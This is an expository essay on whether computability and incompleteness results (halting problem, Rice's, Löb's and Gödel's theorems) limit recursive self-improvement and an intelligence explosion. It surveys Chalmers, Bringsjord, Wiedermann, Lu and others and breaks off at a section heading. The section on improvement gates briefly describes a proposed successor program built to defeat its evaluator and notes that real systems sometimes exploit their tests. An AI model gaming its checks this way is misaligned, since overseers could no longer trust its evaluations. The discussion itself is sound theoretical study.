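# Whether Incompleteness and Undecidability Limit Self-Improving Machines

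## Self-improving machines and the theorems said to limit them

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself or builds a better system, which then does the same. A "successor" is either the program an agent becomes by rewriting itself or a new agent it builds. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to intelligence far beyond the human level through repeated rounds of such improvement.

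Several results in mathematical logic and computability theory, most from the 1930s, concern what a machine can prove or decide about programs, including its own. Some writers conclude that these results set an upper limit on self-improvement, or at least make it formally unreliable. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which theorem they use and exactly what it rules out.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

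The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones in turn.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast this reasoning as three premises:

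- There will be AI, meaning artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human (the equivalence premise).
- If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human (the extension premise).
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse (the amplification premise).

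Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

Good's reasoning supports the amplification premise. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its maker by some margin. If every such system can build another that exceeds it by the same margin, enough repetitions lead to AI++. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks an opponent should challenge this thesis. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5%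 gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point.

The thesis need not hold forever, since a hundred or so decent-sized steps might be enough. Chalmers shows that the argument also works for any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, provided that the abilities people care about increase with it, so the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence.

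These doubts concern how design and intelligence happen to work, and evidence could settle them either way. A theorem would be a different kind of obstacle because engineering could not remove it.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

In 1936, Alan Turing described what is now called a Turing machine. It has a finite number of internal states, a tape of squares that each hold one symbol, and a finite table of rules. For each state and each symbol under the reading head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

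The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds 3 and 4. A number n is written on the tape as n + 1 ones, so the tape starts with four ones, a zero and five ones. The machine replaces the zero with a one and erases two other ones, leaving eight ones, which represent 7.

A Turing machine has an endless tape and no time limit. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can. A proof that no Turing machine can do some task therefore applies to every computer anyone could build. A machine's table of rules is a finite text, so a programmer can give a program as input to another program or to itself.

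A question is undecidable if no program gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. To prove this, suppose that a program H always answers correctly. Then a programmer can use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D uses H to find out whether p halts when run on its own text. D then loops forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "does not halt".

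If D halts when run on its own text, then H outputs "halts", which makes D loop. If D does not halt, then H outputs "does not halt", which makes D stop. Both cases are contradictions, so H cannot exist.

A program can go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false, since the conjecture is that no such number exists. A general halting-checker like H would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, and any other conjecture that a search would refute if it were false.

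### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to every property that depends only on a program's input–output behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has such a property.

For example, suppose that a program could always tell whether another program adds two numbers correctly. To find out whether some program p halts on its own text, we can write a program q that first runs p on that text and, if that run finishes, adds its own two inputs. If p halts, q adds correctly. If p never halts, q never outputs anything, so it does not add correctly. Checking q would therefore show whether p halts on its own text, and the proof above shows that no program can determine this for every p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the general proof, which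 replaces addition with any behaviour of the right kind.

The restriction to behaviour matters because questions about the text of a program can be easy. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. It is also easy to check whether a program stops within a thousand steps on a given input, since one can run it and count.

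### Programs that use their own code

A machine can inspect itself without running into paradox, so self-reference alone does not explain the trouble with the program D. This follows from the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For any mechanical rule f that turns programs into programs, some program n computes the same function as its transformed version f(n).

The proof builds n directly. For any program x, let b(x) be the program that runs x on x's own text, treats the output as a program, and runs that program on whatever input comes in. Let k be a program that, given x, outputs f(b(x)), and take n to be b(k). By the definition of b, n behaves like the program that k outputs when run on k's own text. That program is f(b(k)), which is f(n).

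What follows is more useful than the theorem looks. A programmer may write any program as though its own complete source code were already available to it, and Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program of that description exists. The simplest case is a program that prints itself. English has a version of the trick:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

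Self-reference alone does not prevent self-improvement. An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it produces a copy of it. A self-improving program can likewise contain its own code, simulate itself, or produce an edited copy of itself.

The theorem implies that for any mechanical "improver" of programs, f, there is some program whose input–output behaviour f leaves unchanged. But that program may be worthless or need no improvement, and f may still have made it faster. This result therefore implies little about the limits of a machine that only has to improve the program it has.

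### Formal theories and Gödel's theorems

The remaining results concern proof. Here, a theory T is a set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. T is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including false ones, so its proofs give no reason to believe what they prove.

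Kurt Gödel found in 1931 that arithmetic can describe proofs. If every formula and every proof is given a code number, "there is a proof of A in T" becomes a statement about numbers, written here as Prov(A). A general lemma, the counterpart for sentences of Kleene's theorem for programs, lets one construct a self-referential sentence for any property that arithmetic can express. T proves this sentence equivalent to "the sentence with code number n has the property", where n is the sentence's own code number.

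Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, there are statements that T neither proves nor refutes. Applying the lemma to unprovability gives one such statement, a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "T does not prove G".

Suppose T proves G. A computer can check that proof, and T is strong enough to reproduce the check, so T also proves Prov(G). But T proves that G is equivalent to the denial of Prov(G), so T proves not-G as well and is inconsistent. Suppose instead that T proves not-G. Then T proves that a proof of G exists, when none does, and a sound theory cannot do that. (J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence in 1936 for which consistency alone is enough.)

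G is an artificial sentence, but more natural ones can also be unprovable. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers, which grow enormously at first, all eventually reach 0. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this result, now called Goodstein's theorem. Goodstein had used methods that go beyond PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that a statement is only ever unprovable in some particular theory. Anyone can add G to T as a new axiom, but the enlarged theory then has an unprovable sentence of its own, and so on without end.

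The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. T can carry out the first half of the argument above, so it proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do. Thus PA does not prove that PA is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent in 1936, using a stronger form of induction.

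The second theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but not sound, which is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" added. This theory is consistent because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which the theorem rules out. A machine that reasoned in this theory would never contradict itself, but it would prove the false statement that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually halts.

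### Löb's theorem

T cannot prove its own consistency, nor can it prove in general that its proofs are reliable, even on harmless matters. The reflection principle is the statement, made inside T, that whatever T proves is true. Arithmetic has no formula for truth in general, so the principle is stated separately for each sentence A, as "if T proves A, then A." In a 1955 paper, Martin Löb showed that T proves this statement only when it already proves A.

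*(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky 2020) shows how odd this is with two examples. If PA proved the statement "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5, even though the statement looks entirely safe to anyone who trusts PA. Similarly, a proof in PA that "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" would yield a proof of the conjecture.

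The argument uses a self-referring sentence. Let C be any statement, and construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then C". L resembles "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which leads to paradox, but L avoids paradox because it concerns provability in T rather than truth. Now assume that T proves "if T proves C, then C".

1. Suppose that T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then C", which is equivalent to L. T also proves that T proves L, since it can reproduce the check of any actual proof. Putting the two together, T proves C.
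2. T can carry out the reasoning of step 1 for itself. So T proves "if T proves L, then T proves C".
3. Combine this with the assumption. T now proves "if T proves L, then C".
4. That statement is equivalent to L. So T proves L, this time without supposing anything.
5. By step 1, T proves C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the same proof in symbols, with the three conditions on Prov that it needs. Roughly, if T proves a statement, then T proves that it proves that statement; T can prove that the first condition holds; and T can prove that if A and "if A then B" are both provable in T, so is B. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where C is a contradiction, since "if T proves C, then C" then amounts to the statement that T is consistent.

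None of this is a reason to doubt PA. Yudkowsky points out that people trust it by induction from experience, since everything it has proved so far has turned out to be true. Löb's theorem only means that PA cannot itself prove that everything it proves is true.

### How far the theorems reach

The six results differ in what they apply to, and arguments about self-improvement often slide from one to another.

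| Result | Applies to | Rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | All programs, on machines with unlimited memory | One program that answers correctly for every program and input |
| Rice's theorem | Any property of input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack | One program that decides the property for every program |
| Kleene's theorem | Every mechanical rule that turns programs into programs | A rule that changes the behaviour of every program |
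| Gödel's first theorem | Consistent theories with mechanically checkable axioms and basic facts about addition and multiplication | A proof or a refutation, in T, of every arithmetical statement |
| Gödel's second theorem | Such theories with a modest amount of induction added | A proof in T that T is consistent |
| Löb's theorem | Theories whose Prov meets the three conditions, PA among them | A proof in T of "if T proves A, then A", for any A that T does not prove |

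Some useful theories fall outside the table. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and a program can decide every question in it. The same is true of the elementary theory of the real numbers and of Euclidean geometry.

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting theorem does not strictly apply to them. A machine left to run without new input must either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat itself forever, so an observer who waits long enough can tell whether it will halt. But a single kilobyte of memory has more than 10^2400 possible configurations. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, questions about a fixed finite system can be decidable in principle and still take far too much computation to answer.

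The word "every" is a more important restriction. No single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts, but it is easy to see that a program that only prints 1 and stops will halt. For any single program, a correct halting-checker trivially exists, because either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. A checker that may answer "don't know" is also possible, and the theorems don't prevent it from giving a definite answer in nearly all the cases that come up.

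Hard cases also arise outside the artificial examples that logicians construct, however. The Goldbach search is a program that a student could write. Work that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 shows that there is no general method for deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and such equations are ordinary mathematics. It is an empirical question how often hard cases arise among the changes that a self-improving system would consider.

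Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern theories, and an AI system need not be one. The research note *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* argues that a language model is not a set of axioms and that it is unclear what its "consistency" would mean. The theorems apply when such a system works as a theorem prover or relies on one. Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem apply more widely. A language model that runs in a loop with external memory is a program, and general questions about what such programs will do are undecidable, as they are for other programs.

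Humans are not exempt from these limits either. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose argued later, that people can see that G is true when the machine cannot prove it, so minds must surpass machines. This argument is widely thought to fail. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if T is consistent, and people have no general ability to see whether a theory is consistent. So if a machine has trouble checking its successor, human engineers checking the same program should expect the same kind of trouble.

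### Formal brittleness and three separate claims

Suppose that a self-improving system passes every proposed change through a gate, a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects the change. One proposed change replaces a slow routine with a fast one that gives the right answer on every input if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A gate that requires a proof of correctness must reject the fast routine until it has a proof of the conjecture, even if the routine is flawless. A gate that tests a billion inputs and finds no error will accept the routine without certifying that it works on any other input. Formal brittleness means that a self-improver must either reject some good changes or accept changes that it cannot certify.

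By Rice's theorem, no gate can accept every good change and reject every bad one, if "good" refers to what the program does on all inputs. The term "formally brittle" slightly overstates the problem, because such a system lacks a guarantee that covers every case but need not break or even perform badly.

Gumbau Mezquita draws a much larger conclusion, that only a system which has stopped changing its behaviour, and is to that extent narrow, can have a lasting certificate of safety. The paper treats self-modification as a mechanical rule on programs and uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change. This result is sound, but it is not enough to establish the conclusion. It leaves open whether a particular program could be designed to make only changes that it can prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita counts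 such restrictions as a loss of generality, so the conclusion depends partly on how one defines "general".

Much of the dispute becomes easier to follow once three claims come apart.

Selmer Bringsjord argues from computability theory that there is a ceiling on what a machine can build. According to Chalmers's reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Bringsjord's main point is that machines at the level of Turing machines can never create machines above that level. If the relevant kind of intelligence were above that level, one of Chalmers's three premises would be false, and the intelligence explosion would not happen.

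Another claim, based on Rice's theorem, is that a machine cannot recognise every improvement. On this view, better successors may exist and may even be easy to write, but the machine cannot always tell them from the rest. A system could miss many improvements and still find enough to keep improving, so the claim counts against an intelligence explosion only if the system needs the ones it misses.

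The third claim, that a machine cannot prove its successors trustworthy, comes from Löb's theorem. An agent that reasons in a formal theory T cannot prove that a successor reasoning in the same T is reliable, a problem researchers call the Löbian obstacle. The agent may well be able to build that successor, and tests may show that the successor is better at everything measured. The obstacle stops only an agent that will not act without a proof. In Chalmers's terms, that agent's refusal is a defeater of the disinclination kind, which does not reduce its capacity to build the successor.

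The claims can therefore be true or false independently of each other. Evolution, which Chalmers uses to argue that human-level AI is possible, produced human intelligence without forethought, without a method for recognising every improvement, and without proving anything about the next generation.

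## Whether a machine can build one of a higher computational class

Two machines are in the same computational class if they could solve the same problems given unlimited time and memory, as a laptop and a supercomputer could. A machine of a higher class could solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as the halting problem.

Turing described a machine of this kind in 1939, and Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis described another in 2000, but nobody has built either. Turing's was an ordinary machine with an "oracle" attached, a device that answers a certain kind of uncomputable question on request. He did not explain how an oracle might work, except to say that it could not be a machine. Hamkins and Lewis described the infinite-time Turing machine, which carries on computing after infinitely many steps. It could check every even number against Goldbach's conjecture and then read its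 tape to see whether any had failed.

### Bringsjord's two arguments

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, replied to Chalmers in the 2012 paper *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle*. As Chalmers reports the argument, Turing-level machines form a class M2 and super-Turing machines a class M3. Bringsjord's main argument then has three premises:

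1. Ordinary human-level AI is in M2.
2. A machine in M2 can never create a machine in M3.
3. AI++ would have to be in M3.

If all three premises are true, no series of machines that starts with ordinary AI reaches AI++. Chalmers leaves the third premise implicit in his summary, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The second premise rests on the fact that if one program writes another, a single program can run both in turn. Any questions the new program answers are therefore ones a Turing machine could already answer. A machine in M2 could write a description of an oracle machine, as Turing did, but the description would not supply the oracle.

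Bringsjord also argues that humans are in M3 but the resources they have for creating AI are limited to M2, so AI can never reach the human level. If this is right, the obstacle to an intelligence explosion arises before any machine has improved on its maker.

Bringsjord makes a more cautious argument in a companion paper with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello. They merely suppose that people have powers like those of an infinite-time Turing machine, that AI does not, and that the process of creating AI is computable. These suppositions are consistent with one another and together imply that AI never reaches the human level, so they conclude that human-level AI is not certain to arrive.

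That conclusion is true but weak, because the case for an intelligence explosion never depended on certainty. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the term "singularity", made a similar point in a published comment on the paper. He thought pure deduction was of little use outside mathematics. People who plan for future technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

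### Intelligence within one class

Chalmers objects mainly to the idea that AI++ would have to be in M3. He argues that intelligence in the ordinary sense does not depend on computational class. If humans are in M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein. M2 therefore already contains a gap in intelligence as large as the one AI++ requires, the gap between a mouse and a human. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the upper limit of intelligence within M2.

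If Bringsjord replied that "intelligence" ought to mean computational class, his argument would no longer be about what Good and Chalmers were discussing.

Bringsjord and his two co-authors complain that believers in the singularity never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. They consider a network of machines that reads all the digital information on the planet and uses it to do unprecedented things, such as stopping crimes before they happen. They accept that this is coherent and perhaps even likely, but they do not count it as superintelligence because the machines would have no fundamentally new function. In a 2022 Mind Matters podcast interview, *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, Bringsjord called predictions based on speed "some kind of hardware fetish".

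Vinge answered by imagining a program that passes the Turing test and is then run much faster. He called the result "weak superhumanity" and expected superhuman intelligence to involve a good deal more. Even so, a human-level program running a thousand times faster would do a century's thinking in about five weeks, without leaving M2. Since Bringsjord allows that machines of roughly this kind may arrive, the limit to M2 leaves room for most of what people hope or fear from an intelligence explosion.

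### Machines that act on the physical world

The premise that an M2 machine cannot create an M3 machine is also limited. Chalmers points out that computability theory rules out such creation only when the AI uses nothing except its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. An AI might also observe and manipulate physical processes. If some natural process is not computable, an AI could send out a computable series of instructions that leads to the assembly of a machine that exploits it.

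A Turing machine could build a machine of a higher computational class without paradox, because building instructions are a finite list of symbols and a Turing machine can print any finite list. The finished machine's extra power would come from physics, much as a computer can control a nuclear reactor without containing uranium.

Nobody knows whether such a process exists in nature. One candidate is computing with a black hole. In some solutions of general relativity, a computer outside the black hole could run forever while an observer who falls in receives all its signals within a finite time. The computer could run a program and send a signal if the program halts. If no signal arrived by the end of that time, the observer would know that the program never halts. It is unclear whether a real black hole would allow this.

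If no physical process can do what a machine in M3 requires, neither people nor machines can build one. Bringsjord's conclusion about AI++ would then depend entirely on the premise that superintelligence must be in M3.

### Whether humans are above the Turing level

Chalmers sees little reason to believe that humans are in M3, and adds that it would not help Bringsjord much if they were. Humans are presumably natural systems, so some noncomputational process in nature would have to underlie their intelligence. Engineers might then use the same process in an artificial system. Bringsjord assumes without argument that the resources for creating AI are limited to M2, and that assumption is harder to believe if every human brain exceeds that limit.

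Michael Anissimov, a writer on the singularity who also commented on the companion paper, defended the ordinary view that brains are Turing-level. He argued that cognitive science treats intelligence as a collection of mental algorithms, and that by the Church–Turing thesis a Turing machine can run any algorithm. Bringsjord disputes that intelligence is algorithmic, so the strength of Anissimov's argument depends on the evidence from cognitive science.

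The philosopher William Rapaport wrote the "yes" side of a planned debate book on whether AI will succeed, and Bringsjord was to write the "no" side. In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) treats computability as a logical or mathematical notion, so any proof that some part of cognition is not computable would also have to be logical or mathematical. The best-known attempt at such a proof is the Lucas–Penrose argument from Gödel's theorem. Bringsjord has used Gödelian arguments elsewhere, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) still includes Lucas's version in its case against computational theories of mind.

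Turing answered an argument of this kind in 1950, before Lucas or Penrose wrote. He agreed that every machine has limits, but noted that nobody had proved the human intellect free of them. He added that people often give wrong answers too, so they should not make too much of a machine's error. Outdoing one machine also doesn't show that a person can outdo all machines at once, since some other machine may do better.

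Consistency is the deeper problem. For Lucas's argument to work, the theory T must capture all of a person's own mathematical reasoning, so to see that T's Gödel sentence is true, the person would have to know that this reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Experience gives reason to doubt that anyone could know this. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that those laws led to a contradiction.

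Gödel concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to polynomial equations that no human mind could ever solve. He favoured the first option but did not claim to have proved it.

Ordinary quantum effects in the brain would not put people in M3, because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly. Penrose's proposal requires a noncomputable extension of present-day quantum physics, which no one has found.

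### Wiedermann's bound on human-level intelligence

In a different argument, published in 2012, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann grants that intelligent systems can have more computational power than a Turing machine but still concludes that machines will not surpass humans in kind.

A classical Turing machine receives all its input at the start, and its rules never change. People and other cognitive systems interact with their surroundings, develop over time and have no fixed stopping point. At any moment, a finite system is only a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of possible states. Wiedermann therefore represents a developing system as an endless sequence of automata, each passing some of its states to the next.

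The extra power comes from allowing a sequence that no program can generate. Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen proved that these "evolving automata" are equivalent to interactive Turing machines that receive "advice", meaning strings from outside that depend only on the length of the input so far. With the right advice, such a machine can solve the halting problem. For each length n, the advice specifies the program and input of that length that run longest before halting. The machine runs this computation alongside the one being tested. If the tested program is still running when the other halts, the tested program will never halt.

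The proof shows that suitable advice exists but gives no way to find it. Summarising this work, Roman Yampolskiy writes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that super-Turing machines are possible in theory but that no one can implement them in practice, because the information they need is uncomputable.

Wiedermann uses the arithmetical hierarchy to locate human intelligence among these systems. The hierarchy ranks problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in their statement. The halting problem is on the first level, Sigma-1, because a program halts if there is a step at which it stops. The claim that there are only finitely many twin primes (primes that differ by 2) has the form of level Sigma-2: there is a number x such that, for every larger number y, y and y + 2 are not both prime.

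Wiedermann proposes, without proof, that the power of human-level intelligence is at most Sigma-2. The proposal rests partly on Penrose's suggestion that human minds might be able to decide Sigma-2 questions, and partly on models of computation that never ends. One of these is Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's red-green Turing machine. Every state of this machine is either red or green, and it accepts an input if it eventually stays green forever. Before then it may change colour many times, as a person may change their mind about a hard problem. Such machines recognise exactly the Sigma-2 problems.

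For the halting problem, the machine simulates a program, stays red while the program runs and turns green for good if the program stops. The final colour is always correct, but someone who looks at a red machine cannot tell whether it will turn green later. The model therefore "solves" the problem without giving an observer a way to confirm that a program never stops.

This makes Sigma-2 a very generous upper bound on human ability. Wiedermann does not claim that people can solve every problem at that level, and nothing in the argument shows that they come close. The negative conclusion about machines depends on how superintelligence is defined. If it means the ability to solve problems that humans cannot solve even in principle, Wiedermann sees no known principle that would allow a machine to have it. But Wiedermann also expects future systems to solve the problems that humans can solve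 in principle, much faster and more reliably than humans do. Such systems could easily count as superintelligent in the ordinary sense of the word.

### The busy beaver function

Wiedermann also asks whether exponential growth in computing power could overcome this limit by brute force, and uses the busy beaver problem to show that it could not. The busy beaver value for k is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with k states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape, counting only the machines that eventually halt.

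When Wiedermann wrote, mathematicians knew the values only up to four states. They had found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps and a six-state machine that runs for more than 10^2879 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that 47,176,870 is the value for five states.

No computable function grows as fast as the busy beaver function. Suppose a program could compute, for every k, some number at least as large as the busy beaver value. Then it could also decide whether any k-state machine halts on a blank tape by running the machine for that many steps. A machine that had not stopped by then never would. No program can decide this for every machine, so no program can compute such numbers for every k. If computing power doubles every year, or follows any other computable curve, the busy beaver values will eventually exceed it and stay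 above it.

All of this is correct, but it has little bearing on whether superintelligence is possible. Humans cannot compute the busy beaver function either. They found its first five values by going through the machines of each size and proving that the ones that had not halted never would. A trivial program can print any of these values, and the hard part is proving that the value is correct. A more intelligent system might settle cases that people have been unable to settle, even if it could not settle every case.

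It is hard to find anything people would want from a superintelligence that requires an uncomputable power. Even in mathematics, where such a need seems most likely, a simple program can list every proof from a given set of axioms in order of length, and it will eventually reach any theorem a human could prove from those axioms. The program takes far too long to be useful. A great mathematician's advantage over it is speed, which does not affect computational class.

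Similarly, a chess program could in principle find perfect play by examining every line, but the search is too long for any computer to finish. M2 contains a vast number of problems that are computable but much too hard to solve in practice, so a system could improve for a very long time before the limit of the class affected it.

### Self-modification within a computational layer

A 2026 result applies the reasoning behind Bringsjord's second premise to machines that rewrite themselves. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) present it as one of several theoretical limits on self-improvement. They interpret it to mean that no amount of internal revision produces the qualitative jump in capability that discussions of recursive self-improvement often assume.

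Chien-Ping Lu's *The Computational Boundary of Inference* (2026) defines the "computational layer" of an oracle A as all the yes-or-no problems that a machine can decide with A's help. If A only answers questions that a program could answer, the layer contains just the problems that ordinary computers can decide. The halting problem for machines that use A is always outside A's layer, by essentially the same proof that shows that ordinary programs can't decide the ordinary halting problem.

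Lu models self-modification as a computable rule F that takes the code of one machine and returns the code of the next:

e_(s+1) = F(e_s)

The theorem is that the machine at every finite stage decides only a problem in A's layer. This follows by definition because each e_s is the code of a machine that uses A, and the layer contains everything such machines can decide.

This proof depends only on the assumption that every successor is another machine with the same oracle. It doesn't depend on the machines modifying themselves, and would work equally well if a human engineer chose each successor or someone picked them at random. An AI that built new hardware around a noncomputable physical process would violate that assumption.

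Lu also considers revision with no fixed end, where a system keeps updating its answer to each question and the answer eventually stops changing. With an ordinary computer as the base, such a system can get the halting problem right in the limit. It guesses "does not halt" and switches to "halts" if the program ever stops. More generally, this kind of revision can settle exactly the problems that a machine with an oracle for A's halting problem could decide. This result was known by 1965, and such a system has the same drawback as the red-green machine. In a later version of the paper, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu proves that if a system could always compute a stage at which its answer is correct, the problem was already in the original layer.

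The two versions differ in what they emphasize about AI training. In the earlier one, Lu suggests that training can act as a move to a higher layer, because it builds external guidance, such as human feedback, into the next model. This counts as a move upward only if the guidance made possible a task that no machine in the old layer could do. The later version shows how demanding that condition is, because finite training data is a finite string that a programmer could have written into an ordinary program from the beginning. So training on finite data cannot by itself take a digital system out of its layer.

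If so, all the progress from early chess programs to current language models has taken place within one layer. A measure that does not distinguish those systems cannot be much use for predicting how far the next ones will go. Lu accepts that a system may improve dramatically in practice without leaving its layer, and denies that the theorem makes self-improvement infeasible. The "qualitative jump" that Chen and colleagues rule out must therefore mean a change of computational class, which AI++ does not require. Chen and colleagues also note that none of the impossibility results they survey limits what bounded self-improvement could achieve when combined with human direction.

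No test could show that a system had moved to a higher layer, either. Lu proves that any finite record of yes-or-no answers fits some computable rule and also some rule as hard as the halting problem. Someone who correctly judged whether each of a million programs halts might have an uncomputable power, or might have a computable method that happens to work on those million. For the same reason, no record of what people have done could confirm Bringsjord's claim that humans are in M3.

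## Whether any test can recognise every improvement

A self-improving system that stays within its computational class still has an enormous number of possible successors, most of them worse than its current program. To improve, it needs a way to tell which changes are worth making. The claim that no machine can recognise every improvement is about this ability to tell good changes from bad ones.

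Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) formalise the claim in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They treat the current agent as a program p and a proposed successor as a program q. Each program has a true score, which measures how well it actually performs, and q is an improvement on p if its true score is higher. The true score may be impossible to compute, because an agent's performance can depend on infinitely many inputs or on what happens arbitrarily far in the future.

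The gate that accepts or rejects the change from p to q might be a test suite, an automated code reviewer or a reward model (a neural network that scores another system's output). A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is both sound and complete. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

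### A program that defeats a given gate

The proof uses a very crude true score. A program scores 1 if it halts with output 1 when its input is 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any gate V, there is a program q that does the following on input 0:

1. It runs V to find out whether V accepts the change from p to q.
2. If V accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If V rejects, q outputs 1.

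The program q has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. V always halts, so q does too. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

The crude score keeps the proof short, but the same construction works for any true score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks at least one program above another. The candidate then behaves like the worse program if V accepts it and like the better one if V rejects it.

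Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, since for a fixed p, "scores higher than p" is a property of input–output behaviour. They see the advance in the explicit candidate, which is built to make the gate's decision about it wrong. But logicians have long used the same construction to prove Rice's theorem, so the novelty is mainly in the interpretation. The proof models a proposer that exploits its evaluator, as real systems sometimes exploit their tests.

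It is less clear that a self-improving system loses anything by rejecting q. On input 0, q does the same as a one-line program that prints 1, so a gate could reject q, accept the one-line program and get the same improvement. The theorem is about recognising programs, and the same behaviour can come from code that is easy or hard to check. A system that writes its own candidates can favour the easy kind. Human programmers are in much the same position. The Alignment Forum article *Rice's Theorem* points out that no fully general procedure can check whether code is free of bugs, yet programmers improve software all the time.

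Another gate could judge q correctly by running V on p and q and using V's decision to compute what q will output. That gate would fail on a different candidate, but no single program defeats every gate.

The proof also depends on the requirement that a gate always halts. Without it, an engineer who already knows that p scores 0 could run q and accept it if it ever outputs 1. This method accepts every improvement and nothing else, but it never rejects a program that runs forever. Running the program would not be enough for a more realistic score, such as whether it adds every pair of numbers correctly, because no finite amount of running can confirm that.

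### Searching for one improvement

A self-improving system can make progress by finding one improvement at a time, without classifying every program. Moser and colleagues prove that no search can do even this for every possible source of proposals.

Here a generator is a program that produces an endless list of proposed successors to p. A searcher receives p and the generator's code, and must halt and return either a proposal from the list or "none found". A sound searcher returns only proposals that are improvements. A weakly complete searcher never returns "none found" when the list contains an improvement, but it may return any proposal from the list.

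Every searcher fails on some generator. The generator first proposes a program q, and every later proposal is p. On input 0, q runs the searcher on p and this generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 if it returns anything else.

If the searcher returns q, then q scores 0, so the searcher is unsound. If it returns anything else, then q scores 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so the searcher is unsound if it returns p and incomplete if it returns "none found".

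This goes further than Rice's theorem, which is about sorting all programs into two groups and does not directly cover finding a single example. Access to the generator's code does not help the searcher, even though it appears to make the task easier.

However, the result depends on the rules of the search. A searcher that could write its own candidates would beat this generator by returning the one-line program that prints 1, and so would a designer who used a different generator.

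Dropping the deadline also helps, at least with the crude score and a p known to score 0. A searcher could run all the proposals in parallel, a few steps at a time, and stop when one of them outputs 1. Given the generator above, it would run q, which would run the searcher, which would run q, and so on. The searcher would never stop, but that would not be a mistake, because no proposal would ever output 1 and so the list would contain no improvement.

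### Randomness, secrecy and memory

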